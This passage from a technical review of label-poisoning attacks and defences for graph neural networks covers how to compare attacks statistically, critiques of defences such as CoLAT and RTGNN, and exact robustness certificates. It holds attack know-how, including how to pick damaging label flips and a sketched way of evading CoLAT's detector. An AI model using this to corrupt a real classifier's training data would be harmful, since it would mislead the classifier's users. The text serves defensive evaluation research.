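|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 76.57 (1.89) | 76.38 (2.10) | −0.2 | −2.1 to 1.7 |
| 10% | 69.50 (2.49) | 73.98 (1.03) | 4.5 | 2.6 to 6.3 |
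| 15% | 59.81 (2.23) | 67.50 (2.78) | 7.7 | 5.3 to 10.1 |
| 20% | 55.55 (1.38) | 63.49 (1.26) | 7.9 | 6.7 to 9.2 |
| 30% | 47.47 (1.64) | 52.80 (1.95) | 5.3 | 3.6 to 7.0 |

At a 5 percent budget, the attacks show no detectable difference, though either could still be stronger by up to about two points. At every larger budget, the SGC attack is clearly stronger.

The intervals are probably too narrow to show how much results would vary on Cora-ML in general. Lingam and colleagues describe poisoning one pool of labels and dividing it into training and validation sets in ten ways, so all ten results share the same 280 papers, false labels and test nodes. The intervals include variation from dividing the pool and training the model, but not from the choice of which 280 papers had labels. A lead of seven or eight points may well hold for a different pool, but these data can't confirm it. The 2026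 re-run by Bissessur and colleagues can't either, because it used the same splits.

Uncertainty grows quickly as the number of runs falls. Bissessur and colleagues averaged over five runs, so the confidence interval extends 2.8 standard errors on each side of the average. Their multi-class SGC attack on Pubmed with a 20 percent budget had a standard deviation of 12 points, which gives an interval of about 15 points on each side.

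### Paired differences

The calculation above treats the two sets of ten results as unrelated. If both attacks are run on the same splits, a researcher can subtract the accuracies split by split and test the ten differences instead. Suppose LafAK leaves accuracy at 74, 76 and 79 percent on three splits and the SGC attack leaves it at 73, 75 and 78. The SGC attack is ahead by exactly one point on every split, but this lead looks like noise if the results aren't paired, because each attack's results vary by several points between splits.

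The variance of the paired differences is

$$s_d^2 = s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2,$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the attacks' results across splits. Splits that are hard under one attack are usually hard under the other, which makes $\rho$ positive and the differences steadier than the accuracies. With $\rho = 0.8$, an assumed value, the interval at the 5 percent budget would shrink from 1.9 points on each side to 0.9. Readers can't compute the real interval from the published averages and standard deviations, because it depends on the results for individual splits.

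Some chance variation remains after pairing, because the same division of the pool may put 17 of one attack's false labels into the training set and 11 of the other's. Averaging over several divisions of each pool reduces this variation. The researcher should then treat each pool's average as one observation, since ten divisions of one pool contain less information than ten separate pools.

A few extreme results can also distort averages. Shchur and colleagues warn that accuracies are not normally distributed and that standard deviations give only a rough idea of their spread. On a network of Amazon products, GAT's accuracy averaged 85.7 percent with a standard deviation of 20.3 points, largely because 138 of its 2,000 runs ended below 40 percent. Its median, however, was close to that of the other GNNs.

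Counting the splits each attack wins is less sensitive to such outliers. If two attacks are equally strong, one or the other will win at least nine of ten independent splits only about 2 percent of the time. Lingam and colleagues counted which attack left the lowest accuracy on each split of Cora-ML and Citeseer, across all their models, and variants of the linear surrogate attack won most often. That count favours the linear family a little, because it included several similar linear variants but only one version of LafAK. Counting wins between just two attacks, chosen in advance, avoids this bias.

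### Equal effort in tuning the attacks

Attacks also have settings, and tuning only one of two attacks distorts a comparison, as does leaving the defender untuned. In the 2024 experiments, the linear surrogate attack's penalty $\lambda$ was tuned in a separate search, the earlier attacks were tuned over the ranges their authors had suggested, and the meta attack ran with fixed settings. Ngo and colleagues, who study attacks on edges, tuned the attackers' surrogates and the defenders' models over the same grid of settings.

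In the worst-case setting, the attacker knows the test labels, so it may choose hyperparameters by their effect on test accuracy. Any competing attack must be allowed to do the same, and the training runs used for choosing must be separate from those used for reporting. Otherwise, random variation makes the chosen values look more effective than they are. If seven values of $\lambda$ are equally good and each average accuracy has a standard error of 0.6 points, the lowest of the seven averages will typically be 0.8 points too low.

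Comparing an attack with a simple baseline shows whether its added complexity makes it stronger. Ngo and colleagues included an attack that needs little computation and changes edges around nodes chosen by degree and features. It was the strongest in 18 of 45 poisoning tests on defended models, ahead of six more elaborate methods. For label poisoning, an equivalent baseline flips labels at random between the same classes as the attack being tested.

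### Approximations on large graphs

An attack run on a large graph may differ from the one named in the table. When Bissessur and colleagues attacked ogbn-arxiv piece by piece, the NTK attack with a 5 percent budget lowered a GCN's accuracy by only 0.9 points, well within the 3.5-point spread of the clean result. The two-class SGC attack of 2024 had reduced a GCN's accuracy to 48.2 percent with the same nominal budget.

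Besides ignoring influence between pieces, this approach can restrict which labels the attacker flips. If each piece gets its own 5 percent budget, the attacker can't concentrate flips in the pieces where they do the most damage. The two most common classes may also differ between pieces, so a two-class attack could end up flipping labels among many classes. The 2026 paper doesn't specify how it divided the budget or chose the classes.

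The attacks on the pieces did substantial damage at larger budgets. The multi-class SGC attack reduced accuracy to 64.4 percent at a 10 percent budget and 39.2 percent at 20 percent. It needed more than twice as many label flips to do the damage reported in 2024, but the attacks and target models also differed, so the approximation may explain only part of the gap.

Working on part of a graph doesn't always weaken an attack. Ngo and colleagues found that SGA, which searches only a small subgraph around its target node, was the strongest of the three edge attacks that finished on ogbn-arxiv. SGA tries to change the prediction for a single node, and that prediction depends mostly on the node's surroundings. A label poisoning attack targets all the test nodes at once, so cutting the graph can weaken it more.

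A researcher can measure how much an approximation weakens an attack by comparing it with the full attack on a graph small enough to run both. Pubmed is a good candidate, because its kernel matrix would take about 1.6 gigabytes in single precision. If cutting Pubmed into pieces weakens the NTK attack by several points, the attack's result on ogbn-arxiv is a poor estimate of what the full attack could do.

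If an attack doesn't finish, there is no accuracy result to compare with other attacks. LafAK exceeded the time limit on ogbn-arxiv in 2024, which shows a limitation of that implementation but not how harmful its label flips would have been. Ngo and colleagues stopped any experiment that took more than 120 hours and marked it as out of resources. Reporting the time limit helps readers distinguish slow attacks from weak ones.

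### The comparison step by step

The following procedure compares two attacks on Cora-ML with a GCN as the defender's model.

1. List what the attackers know about the features, edges, labels and defender, and give both the same information.
2. Draw ten random pools of 280 labelled nodes, and use all other nodes for testing. Publish the lists.
3. Set the budgets as numbers of labels in the pool: 14, 28, 42, 56 and 84. Let both attacks flip labels between the same classes.
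4. Tune both attacks with the same number of trials, using training runs that won't count towards the results.
5. Compute the false labels for each pool and budget, and add a random baseline with the same classes. Count the labels that changed, and record the running time and any approximation.
6. Divide each pool into 140 training and 140 validation labels after the attack, in the same way for every attack.
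7. Tune the GCN from scratch for the clean labels and for each poisoned set, with 20 trials each time.
8. Retrain the chosen model from three sets of starting weights, the same three for every attack, and average the test accuracies.
9. Subtract the two attacks' accuracies pool by pool. For each budget, report the average difference, its 95 percent interval and all ten values, along with the loss relative to clean labels.

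The defender trains on 16 sets of labels per pool, one clean and three poisoned for each of five budgets. With 20 tuning trials and three final runs per set, ten pools require 3,680 training runs. Testing seven settings for each attack, with one run per pool and budget, adds 700. At the 10.2 seconds per run that Lingam and colleagues measured on an A100 graphics processor, the 4,380 runs take about 12 hours. Adding Citeseer and Pubmed brings the total to about 42 hours, or 87 hours on the older K80 processor. These totals exclude the time needed to compute the attacks, which is short for the SGC attack but longer for the meta attack.

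Ngo and colleagues needed about 453,000 training runs to evaluate seven edge attacks on six graphs, partly because attacks that target a single node require retraining the model for each target. For a label poisoning attack, one retrained model is enough to measure the attack's effect on all the test nodes.

Ten pools are enough to detect large differences but not small ones. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of two points, the confidence interval extends 1.4 points on each side, and narrowing that to one point would take about 18 pools. On ogbn-arxiv, where the official split fixes the labelled nodes, a researcher can repeat only the training. If each run took five minutes, the full procedure would take about 15 days on one processor. Reducing the number of tuning trials equally for the clean labels and every attack would save most of that time without favouring any attack.

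## Models built to withstand wrong labels

A defender who suspects that some labels are false can train a model designed to tolerate them. Earlier studies mostly tested their attacks on models without such protection, which Lingam and colleagues count as one of the six faults. If a defence that is easy to deploy stops an attack, the damage to an ordinary GCN matters much less. The criticism applies less to LafAK than to the other early attacks, because Zhang and colleagues also published a community-based defence, CPGCN (CP for short), in the paper that introduced LafAK.

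CP is still one of very few defences designed for deliberately poisoned labels on graphs, so researchers also test models designed for random label noise. These models may or may not help against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

### Defences that draw on edges and features

CP divides the graph into communities, which are groups of nodes with many edges among themselves. It doesn't need the class labels for this, so flipping them leaves the communities unchanged. The GCN then learns to predict each node's community as well as its class, by minimising

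$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{community}}.$$

Weights that fit a few false class labels will often predict the communities less well, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that counts against them.

Qian, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Training of Graph Neural Networks via Noise Governance*, proposed RTGNN, which tries to find the wrong labels during training. It works as follows:

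1. Add links between labelled and unlabelled nodes that have similar features.
2. Train two GCNs from different starting weights and add up their losses on each labelled node.
3. Treat labels with a low combined loss as correct. The cut-off tightens during training, but at least half of the labels always pass.
4. If both GCNs confidently predict a different class for a suspect node, train on that class instead. Give the remaining suspect labels a weight of 0.1 or 0.01.
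5. Add predicted labels for unlabelled nodes on which both GCNs confidently agree.
6. Penalise disagreement between the two GCNs and between neighbouring nodes.

Step 3 relies on neural networks' tendency to learn common patterns before exceptions. A randomly flipped label is usually an exception, so its loss stays high for a while. But a learned attack flips the labels of influential nodes, and several such flips can form a pattern. The GCNs may then learn the false labels early and flag correct labels nearby as suspect.

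PIGNN comes from Du, Bian and colleagues (2021), in *Noise-robust Graph Learning by Estimating and Leveraging Pairwise Interactions*. It trains one network on the edges alone to estimate how likely two nodes are to belong together:

$$y_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-h_i^{\top}h_j)},$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the network's representations of the two nodes. A separate network learns the classes, with a penalty if its own representations disagree with these estimates. The reasoning is that information about pairs contains fewer errors. If two papers on the same topic both get the same wrong label, it is still true that they belong together. On Cora with 40 percent of the labels flipped under asymmetric random noise, PIGNN raised accuracy from 51.4 to 58.7 percent. With clean labels, it lowered accuracy from 80.4 to 78.0 percent.

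CRGNN uses contrastive training. As Bissessur and colleagues describe it, the method makes altered copies of the graph by hiding some features and changing some edges, then trains the network to represent each node similarly in every copy. It also adjusts the classification loss during training to limit overfitting to wrong labels.

All four defences use edges and features to group nodes, but only the labels show which class each group belongs to. Suppose five papers in a community of 30 are labelled, and an attacker changes three of those labels to the same false topic. A defence can identify the community perfectly and still give all 30 papers the wrong topic. These defences should therefore work best when wrong labels are a scattered minority within each group.

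### Performance under random noise

The NoisyGL benchmark by Wang and colleagues uses eight graphs to compare a GCN with ten methods designed for noisy labels on graphs, including these four, and seven general methods for noisy labels. Most of the general methods did about as well as the plain GCN. On most graphs, at least one of the ten graph methods beat the GCN, but none of the ten did on Flickr, a social network whose edges often join different classes.

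The benchmark also measured how much a wrong label harms predictions for the nodes around it. The table gives accuracy on Cora's unlabelled nodes when 30 percent of the labels were randomly wrong.

| Model | Next to a correct label | No labelled neighbour | Next to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 80.8 | 72.0 | 51.6 |
| CP | 80.9 | 72.3 | 51.5 |
| RTGNN | 75.5 | 73.4 | 69.5 |
| NRGNN | 83.1 | 81.3 | 78.8 |

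CP's results were almost the same as the undefended GCN's in every column. RTGNN and NRGNN reduced the local damage considerably. Both link unlabelled nodes to similar labelled ones, an idea RTGNN took from the older NRGNN. The extra links give each node more labels to learn from, so a single wrong one has less influence. On a dense network of Amazon products, where nodes have about 31 neighbours instead of four, even the undefended GCN was only five points less accurate on nodes next to a wrong label than on nodes next to a correct one.

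Unlike an attacker's, the benchmark's label flips don't depend on a node's features or position. Wang and colleagues identify feature-dependent noise as a gap in the research.

### The 2024 attacks on defended models

Qian and colleagues reported that RTGNN reached 72.1 percent accuracy on Cora with 40 percent pair noise, while a GCN reached 59.3 percent. Lingam and colleagues then tested RTGNN against their own attacks and found that poisoning only 10 percent of the labels severely damaged it. Their attacks also did heavy damage to CP. The two-class versions of these attacks resemble pair noise because each flipped label moves to one fixed class, but the attacker chooses which nodes to mislabel.

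The two RTGNN results are compatible because one concerns random label flips and the other concerns deliberately chosen ones. The original result is also less secure than it looks. Qian and colleagues used three times as many nodes for validation (15 percent) as for training (5 percent). They may also have used the same split for all five runs, since their reported spread for a GCN with 40 percent pair noise was only 0.6 points, whereas Wang and colleagues found 3.5 points over ten runs with random splits.

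Lingam and colleagues also attacked AblationGCN, a model with proven guarantees against changes to node features. They reasoned that a false label can be seen as an extreme feature change. On Cora-ML, the two-class SGC attack lowered AblationGCN's accuracy from 79.2 percent to 66.3 percent with a 10 percent budget and 46.6 percent with a 30 percent budget. An ordinary tuned GCN did slightly better under the same attack, with 69.5 and 47.5 percent accuracy at those budgets. These results don't contradict the guarantee, which covers only features, but they show that its protection didn't carry over to false labels.

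### How visible the flips are

Lingam and colleagues argue that even when most citations stay within a topic, a defender can't spot false labels by comparing papers with their neighbours. Their reason is that poisoning barely changes homophily, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class. With a 10 percent budget, the two-class SGC attack lowered homophily from 82 to 79 percent on Cora-ML and left it at 84 percent on Pubmed. The defender also doesn't know the homophily before the attack.

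This shows that a graph-wide average can't reveal an attack, as expected when the attacker relabels at most 3 percent of the nodes. Individual flips may still be detectable, because on Cora-ML about four fifths of a typical paper's neighbours share its true topic, and far fewer will share a false one.

The defender doesn't know most of the neighbours' topics and has to predict them with a model trained on the poisoned labels. In Cora-ML, a paper has 5.7 neighbours on average, but only about 0.6 labelled neighbours when the graph has 280 labels. A search for mismatches would also flag some correct labels. If one correctly labelled paper in ten sits among papers on other topics, the search would flag about 25 of the 252 correct labels, nearly as many as the 28 false ones.

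### How CoLAT works

The most recent defence, which Bissessur and colleagues published in 2026, uses such mismatches to guide its training. CoLAT stands for contrastive label-flipping for adversarial training. Adversarial training deliberately exposes a model to harmful changes while it learns, and CoLAT does this by changing more labels. It trains two GCNs, a classifier and a detector, and repeats five steps:

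1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update the detector on the current labels.
3. Score each labelled node by how badly its label clashes with its neighbourhood.
4. Select the $k$ nodes with the highest scores, where $k$ is 3, 5 or 10 percent of the labels.
5. Give each selected node the class that the classifier considers least likely, other than its current label.

The detector gives every node a vector $z_i$ of length 1. For two linked nodes, its loss is

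$$1 - z_i^{\top}z_j \;\text{ if their labels match,}\qquad \max(0,\; z_i^{\top}z_j - \gamma)\;\text{ if they differ.}$$

This loss rewards similar vectors for neighbours with the same label and penalises neighbours with different labels if their similarity exceeds the margin $\gamma$. A node's score is its average loss over all its edges. Because a GCN averages over neighbours, linked nodes tend to have similar vectors whatever their labels. Suppose a node shares its label with all its neighbours, its similarity to each is 0.9, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. Its score is 0.1, but rises to 0.4 if an attacker changes its label.

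The formula requires a label at both ends of each edge, but few edges join two labelled nodes. With 140 training labels placed at random on Cora-ML, about 20 edges do. With 60 on Pubmed, the expected number is below one. The detector must therefore get labels for the other nodes from another source, which the paper doesn't specify. It could reasonably use the classifier's predictions, but not the dataset's stored labels, which include the true classes of the test nodes. Anyone re-running CoLAT should check which labels the code uses before relying on the results.

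Bissessur and colleagues present steps 3 to 5 as an approximation to

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{H}\;\mathcal{L}(\theta; A, X, H),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and at most $k$ of the labels in $H$ may change. They call the inner maximisation intractable. But for fixed weights, the loss has a separate term for each node, so sorting the nodes by how much a new label would raise their loss solves it exactly. The hard problem is the real attacker's, who has to predict what the model will learn from the changed labels. CoLAT's objective leaves that part out.

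### Results on Cora-ML, Pubmed and Actor

The table gives CoLAT's accuracy, with its gain over an undefended GCN in brackets. With clean labels, CoLAT reached 83.8 percent on Cora-ML and 81.7 percent on Pubmed, slightly more than the GCN on both.

| Graph | Attack | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | NTK, two-class | 83.1 (+6.3) | 77.7 (+13.0) | 66.9 (+13.1) | 53.4 (+7.2) |
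| Cora-ML | SGC, multi-class | 82.3 (+6.3) | 78.8 (+12.1) | 74.7 (+25.3) | 67.4 (+31.8) |
| Cora-ML | LafAK | 82.1 (+2.1) | 79.0 (+5.3) | 70.1 (+8.6) | 62.2 (+10.2) |
| Pubmed | NTK, two-class | 77.0 (+3.5) | 77.1 (+7.8) | 74.5 (+26.3) | 76.4 (+41.2) |
| Pubmed | SGC, multi-class | 79.0 (+4.1) | 78.4 (+4.2) | 74.9 (+14.7) | 71.1 (+21.3) |
| Pubmed | LafAK | 72.1 (0.0) | 80.9 (+13.1) | 72.3 (+16.0) | 71.4 (+23.1) |

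Many of these gains are much larger than the spread over five runs, but the individual values are less reliable. On Pubmed, for example, doubling LafAK's budget from 5 to 10 percent seems to raise CoLAT's accuracy by nearly nine points, but the increase is probably noise.

The two-class NTK attack with a 30 percent budget hurt CoLAT far more on Cora-ML than on Pubmed, which fits the limit on what edges and features can reveal. On Pubmed, the attack makes about 18 training labels wrong, and the two targeted classes should have at least 40 of the 60 training labels, so most of their labels stay correct. On Cora-ML, it makes about 42 labels wrong. Most labels in the two targeted classes are then wrong unless those classes hold at least 84 of the 140 training labels, which is unlikely with seven classes.

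CoLAT depends on neighbours sharing a class, which they usually don't in the Actor network. With clean labels, it was 1.7 points less accurate there than the undefended GCN. Under the NTK attack with budgets of 5 to 20 percent, it was up to 0.9 points less accurate. It helped against the multi-class SGC attack, raising accuracy from 20.0 to 24.4 percent with a 10 percent budget and from 10.8 to 14.4 percent with a 30 percent budget. A variant whose detector ignored the edges did slightly better, reaching 25.1 and 16.2 percent.

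On Amazon-ratings, another graph with low homophily, CoLAT lowered accuracy on clean labels from 44.1 to 38.9 percent and did worse than the undefended GCN in eight of twelve poisoned settings.

### Ablations

Bissessur and colleagues removed or replaced parts of CoLAT on Cora-ML to see which ones mattered. Most of the benefit disappeared when they selected nodes by classification loss instead of the detector's score. Under the NTK attack with a 30 percent budget, this variant gained 0.4 points over the undefended GCN, while the full method gained 7.2. (The paper's text gives 13 points for the full method, which matches its results for a 20 percent budget.) Selecting by classification loss comes close to following the stated objective, so CoLAT's success probably doesn't come from solving that objective well.

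Another variant used the detector once to change suspicious labels, then trained an ordinary classifier on the result. With a 20 percent budget, it gained about 1 point under the NTK attack and 8 under the multi-class SGC attack, compared with 13 and 25 for the full method. Under LafAK, it gained about 5 points, compared with 8.6 for the full method. A third variant, which relabelled the nodes that fitted their neighbourhoods best, had an accuracy of only 68.7 percent with clean labels.

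CoLAT's accuracy gains can't come only from removing false labels. In one training run, the multi-class SGC attack had poisoned 28 labels. CoLAT restored 10 of them to the true class, moved 7 to a different wrong class and changed 13 correct labels. This left 31 wrong labels, yet test accuracy was 12 points higher than without the defence. In a run under the NTK attack, CoLAT restored no labels and still raised accuracy by 10 points.

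The detector found poisoned nodes far more often than chance would. In the first run, 17 of the 30 nodes that CoLAT relabeled were poisoned, compared with about one in ten labels overall. It is less clear why 10 of those 17 got their true class back, because CoLAT assigns the class with the lowest predicted probability, which is seldom the true one when the classifier is reasonably accurate.

Much of the gain may come from the repeated label changes, since a classifier can't memorise a false label that keeps changing. Bissessur and colleagues didn't run a control that relabels the same number of randomly chosen nodes in every round. If the gain were nearly as large with this control, the detector would matter less than the ablations suggest.

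### The baselines in the CoLAT study

The study avoids several of the older faults by using the 2024 splits and protocol, including poisoned validation labels, on the three citation graphs. The table compares the defences on Cora-ML, and the loss is the difference between its first two columns.

| Model | Clean labels | NTK, 10% budget | Loss | Multi-class SGC, 20% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended GCN | 82.7 | 64.7 | 18.0 | 49.3 |
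| CP | 81.2 | 65.6 | 15.6 | 58.0 |
| RTGNN | 63.0 | 58.9 | 4.1 | 51.5 |
| PIGNN | 82.4 | 67.3 | 15.1 | 69.1 |
| CRGNN | 80.9 | 63.1 | 17.8 | 49.3 |
| CoLAT | 83.8 | 77.7 | 6.0 | 74.7 |

RTGNN's 63.0 percent with clean labels is suspiciously low. Wang and colleagues measured at least 69.5 percent in every group of nodes on the closely related Cora graph, even though 30 percent of the labels were wrong. Citeseer allows a closer comparison, because Qian and colleagues used the same 2,110-node version as Bissessur and colleagues. Qian and colleagues reported 74.5 percent for RTGNN with 10 percent of the labels randomly wrong, but Bissessur and colleagues measured 63.9 percent with slightly more training labels, all of them clean.

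The choice of settings may explain much of this. Qian and colleagues used 128 hidden units, while the CoLAT study gave every model 16. Qian and colleagues also tuned four of RTGNN's own settings, while the CoLAT study tuned only one of those four, plus two that the original had fixed. After tuning, the CoLAT study kept RTGNN's settings fixed, as it did for every other model.

For two co-authorship networks, the study instead tuned each configuration with 15 trials, and RTGNN did much better. On the physics network, it reached 92.1 percent with clean labels and 92.5 percent under the NTK attack with a 10 percent budget, where CoLAT reached 90.6 percent. RTGNN is therefore not weak in general, and its results on Cora-ML are poor evidence of how CoLAT compares with a well-tuned RTGNN.

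The CoLAT study did not include NRGNN in its comparison, although it used the benchmark's code for its baselines. In the benchmark's results for Cora, NRGNN had performed best on nodes next to wrongly labeled ones. It would have been a harder test than CRGNN, which barely differed from an undefended GCN.

Training may also have stopped at different points for CoLAT and the baselines. The paper mentions early stopping for CoLAT, but for the baselines it specifies only 200 rounds of training. If the baselines ran for all 200 rounds, they had more time to memorise false labels.

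### No attack aimed at CoLAT

The LafAK, NTK and SGC attacks compute their flips for simplified GCNs, and none accounts for CoLAT's detector or relabelling. Bissessur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attack designed for their defence and that such an attack might weaken it. They think it would be difficult to build because the attacker would have to model the selection of nodes and the changing labels together.

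In a simpler but still informative test, an attacker could use the existing attacks to generate many sets of false labels, with different penalties and pairs of classes. The attacker would then train CoLAT on each set and keep the one that harms it most. CoLAT trains in 7.7 seconds on the physics network, so training on 100 sets would take about 13 minutes.

An attacker might also be able to exploit the scoring rule by giving the same false topic to a group of linked papers. Edges within the group would join matching labels and add little to the scores, so only edges leaving the group would connect conflicting labels. Sparse labels would limit this strategy, because an attacker can relabel only nodes that have labels. But if the detector relies on the classifier's predictions, the false labels might spread to unlabelled neighbours and hide the conflict there too. Mujkanovic and colleagues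 found that defences against edge attacks were much weaker once the attacker knew about them, so CoLAT's results are best read as evidence of robustness to existing attacks.

### How the same faults distort a ranking of defences

An evaluation flaw that makes an attack look strong doesn't affect every model equally. Suppose an untuned GCN keeps 60 percent accuracy under attack and an untuned defended model keeps 65. Suppose also that tuning adds eight points to the GCN but only two to the defended model, which already limits overfitting. The tuned GCN would then lead by 68 percent to 67. Someone who compared only the untuned models would credit the defence with a benefit that a defender could get more simply by adjusting the GCN's weight decay.

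CoLAT's largest gain on Cora-ML, 31.8 points, might have been smaller if the GCN it was compared with had been retuned. The gain comes from the multi-class SGC attack, and there is some evidence that multi-class attacks do more damage to models with fixed settings than to models that the defender retunes.

Fixed settings can also favour one defence over another. In the CoLAT study, PIGNN had no settings of its own to tune, while RTGNN had several, so a poor search would hurt RTGNN more. An oversized clean validation set would instead favour RTGNN, because a method with many settings benefits most from accurate tuning.

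The ranking of models also depends on how damage is measured. Under the NTK attack on Cora-ML, RTGNN loses less accuracy than any other model in the table, including CoLAT, but it also ends with the lowest accuracy. A model that learns little from correct labels has little accuracy to lose when labels are poisoned, so a fair ranking needs both the clean accuracy and the accuracy under attack.

Finally, a ranking can depend on which attack the researcher picks. With a 20 percent budget on Cora-ML, PIGNN beat the undefended GCN by almost 20 points under the multi-class SGC attack. But an attacker would choose whichever attack does the most damage to the model in use, so the table gives each model's lowest accuracy across the NTK, multi-class SGC and LafAK attacks.

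| Model | Lowest accuracy, 20% budget | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|
| CoLAT | 66.9 | NTK |
| CP | 53.3 | NTK |
| PIGNN | 51.6 | NTK |
| Undefended GCN | 49.3 | Multi-class SGC |
| CRGNN | 49.3 | Multi-class SGC |
| RTGNN | 47.8 | NTK |

PIGNN's lead over the undefended GCN shrinks to 2.3 points, and CP overtakes PIGNN. CoLAT still leads the GCN by more than 17 points. Testing CoLAT against an attack designed for it could only lower its worst result, and so reduce this lead.

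## Certificates and the exact worst case

With a 20 percent budget on Cora-ML, CoLAT's lowest accuracy under three attacks was 66.9 percent. A better attack might lower it to 60 percent or to 20, and comparing the three attacks with each other gives no clue which. A robustness certificate approaches the worst case from the other side. It is a proof that no choice of label flips within a budget can change a given prediction, or more than a given number of predictions. For one model, one set of training labels and one budget,

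$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under any tested attack}.$$

If a certificate guarantees 50 percent accuracy and the best known attack lowers accuracy to 67 percent, that attack is at most 17 points short of the strongest possible one. Without the certificate, the shortfall could be anything from zero to 67 points.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calls a method sound if all its guarantees are true, and complete if it also finds every guarantee that holds. A sound but incomplete method gives a lower bound that may be far below the worst case. A method with both properties gives the exact worst case, as the exhaustive search on the 93-node graph did.

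### A very wide network as a support vector machine

Sabanayagam and colleagues derived the first exact certificate for neural networks against label poisoning. Their method replaces the GNN with a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier whose training an optimisation program can describe exactly. With two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the SVM gives test node $t$ the score

$$p_t = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

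and predicts the class from its sign. There are $m$ labelled nodes, $Q_{ti}$ measures the similarity between nodes $t$ and $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is a weight between 0 and a constant $C$. Training chooses the weights by solving

$$\min_{\alpha}\; -\sum_i \alpha_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} y_i y_j \alpha_i\alpha_j Q_{ij} \quad\text{with}\quad 0\le\alpha_i\le C.$$

The replacement works because, when $Q$ is a network's neural tangent kernel, the SVM is known to make the same predictions as an infinitely wide version of that network trained with the soft-margin loss. This loss penalises every training node whose score, multiplied by its label, is below 1. Lingam and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel as an attack surrogate.

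The certificate for one test node then takes four steps:

1. Write the attack as a two-level problem. The attacker picks labels $\tilde{y}$ within the budget to push $p_t$ as far as possible towards the other class, and the weights $\alpha$ must solve the training problem for those labels.
2. Replace the training problem with its optimality conditions.
3. Rewrite every product of variables as a set of linear constraints.
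4. Solve the result, a mixed-integer linear program, with a standard solver. If even the worst score keeps its original sign, no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

The optimality conditions in step 2 sort the labelled nodes into three cases. Let $g_i = \tilde{y}_i\sum_j \tilde{y}_j\alpha_j Q_{ij}$ be node $i$'s score multiplied by its label. A node with $\alpha_i = 0$ must have $g_i \ge 1$, a node with $\alpha_i = C$ must have $g_i \le 1$, and a node with $0 < \alpha_i < C$ must have $g_i = 1$. Because the SVM's training problem is convex, any weights that meet these conditions are optimal. An ordinary GCN's training problem isn't convex, so the same step would allow weights that training would never reach.

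Step 3 is possible because a label takes only two values. For example, the constraints

$$0 \le \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde{y}_i), \qquad 0 \le \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde{y}_i)$$

force $z_i$ to equal $\tilde{y}_i\alpha_i$. With $\tilde{y}_i = 1$ they leave only $z_i = \alpha_i$, and with $\tilde{y}_i = -1$ only $z_i = -\alpha_i$. The program also needs yes-or-no variables to record each node's label and which of the three cases applies, which makes three per labelled node.

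No step is an approximation, so the answer is exact for the SVM and the infinitely wide network. When a prediction is not safe, the solver also returns the labels that change it. The same program therefore produces both the certificate and the strongest possible attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues used it to find the single label flip on the Karate Club network that halved the accuracy of an infinitely wide GCN.

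### Per-node and collective certificates

A per-node certificate lets the attacker choose new flips for every test node. Suppose a model has three test nodes, the attacker may flip one of three labels, and each label affects only the prediction for a different node. Every node can be attacked, so the per-node count of safe nodes is zero out of three. But the defender trains once, on one poisoned set of labels, and any single flip leaves two of the three predictions unchanged.

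A collective certificate computes this second number. It gives every test node $t$ a binary variable $c_t$, equal to 1 if the node's prediction changes, and maximises the sum of these variables over one choice of labels shared by all test nodes. This matches the goal of the attacker in the two-level problem, who wants to lower accuracy over the whole test set.

The two kinds of certificate can give very different results. On the six-class Citeseer graph with 120 training labels, a very wide GCN classified 66.0 percent of the test nodes correctly. Only 10.7 percent were both correct and provably safe against one flip, and none were safe against two. Every correctly classified node therefore has some pair of flips that would change its prediction. The pair is usually different from its neighbour's, so this doesn't mean that two flips reduce the model's accuracy to zero.

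A per-node count is a valid but very loose lower bound for the collective problem, because a prediction that no attack can change also holds under whichever attack the attacker picks. On a two-class part of Cora-ML with a 20 percent budget, the per-node certificate guaranteed no predictions for any architecture, while the collective certificate guaranteed that 43.6 percent of a GCN's predictions would survive any one attack.

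### The plateau at middle budgets

The table gives collective results from Sabanayagam and colleagues, averaged over five runs. Each entry is the *certified ratio*, the share of predictions that stay the same under the single most damaging choice of label flips within the budget, whether or not those predictions were correct. The Cora-ML and Citeseer graphs contain only the two largest classes. With ten training labels per class, a budget of 5 percent is one flip and a budget of 30 percent is six.

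| Graph and model | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, GCN | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Cora-ML, SGC | 88.8 | 63.2 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 45.2 | 42.0 | 8.4 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| Polblogs, SGC | 95.6 | 89.6 | 68.4 | 45.2 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 1.6 |
| Citeseer, GCN | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

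On Polblogs, flipping two labels does almost as much damage to a GCN as flipping six. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus, though often weaker ones, on other graphs and architectures. They don't identify the cause. A plateau became more pronounced when they made a synthetic graph denser, but graph structure can't be the whole explanation, because a network that ignored the edges also had a plateau.

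A simple explanation would be that flipping a few labels is enough to make the model put nearly every node in one class. With two classes, the attacker would choose the class predicted less often before the attack, so only the predictions for that class, a little under half of the total, would stay the same. To change those as well, the attacker would have to make the model learn the two classes the wrong way round, which should require flipping about half of the labels.

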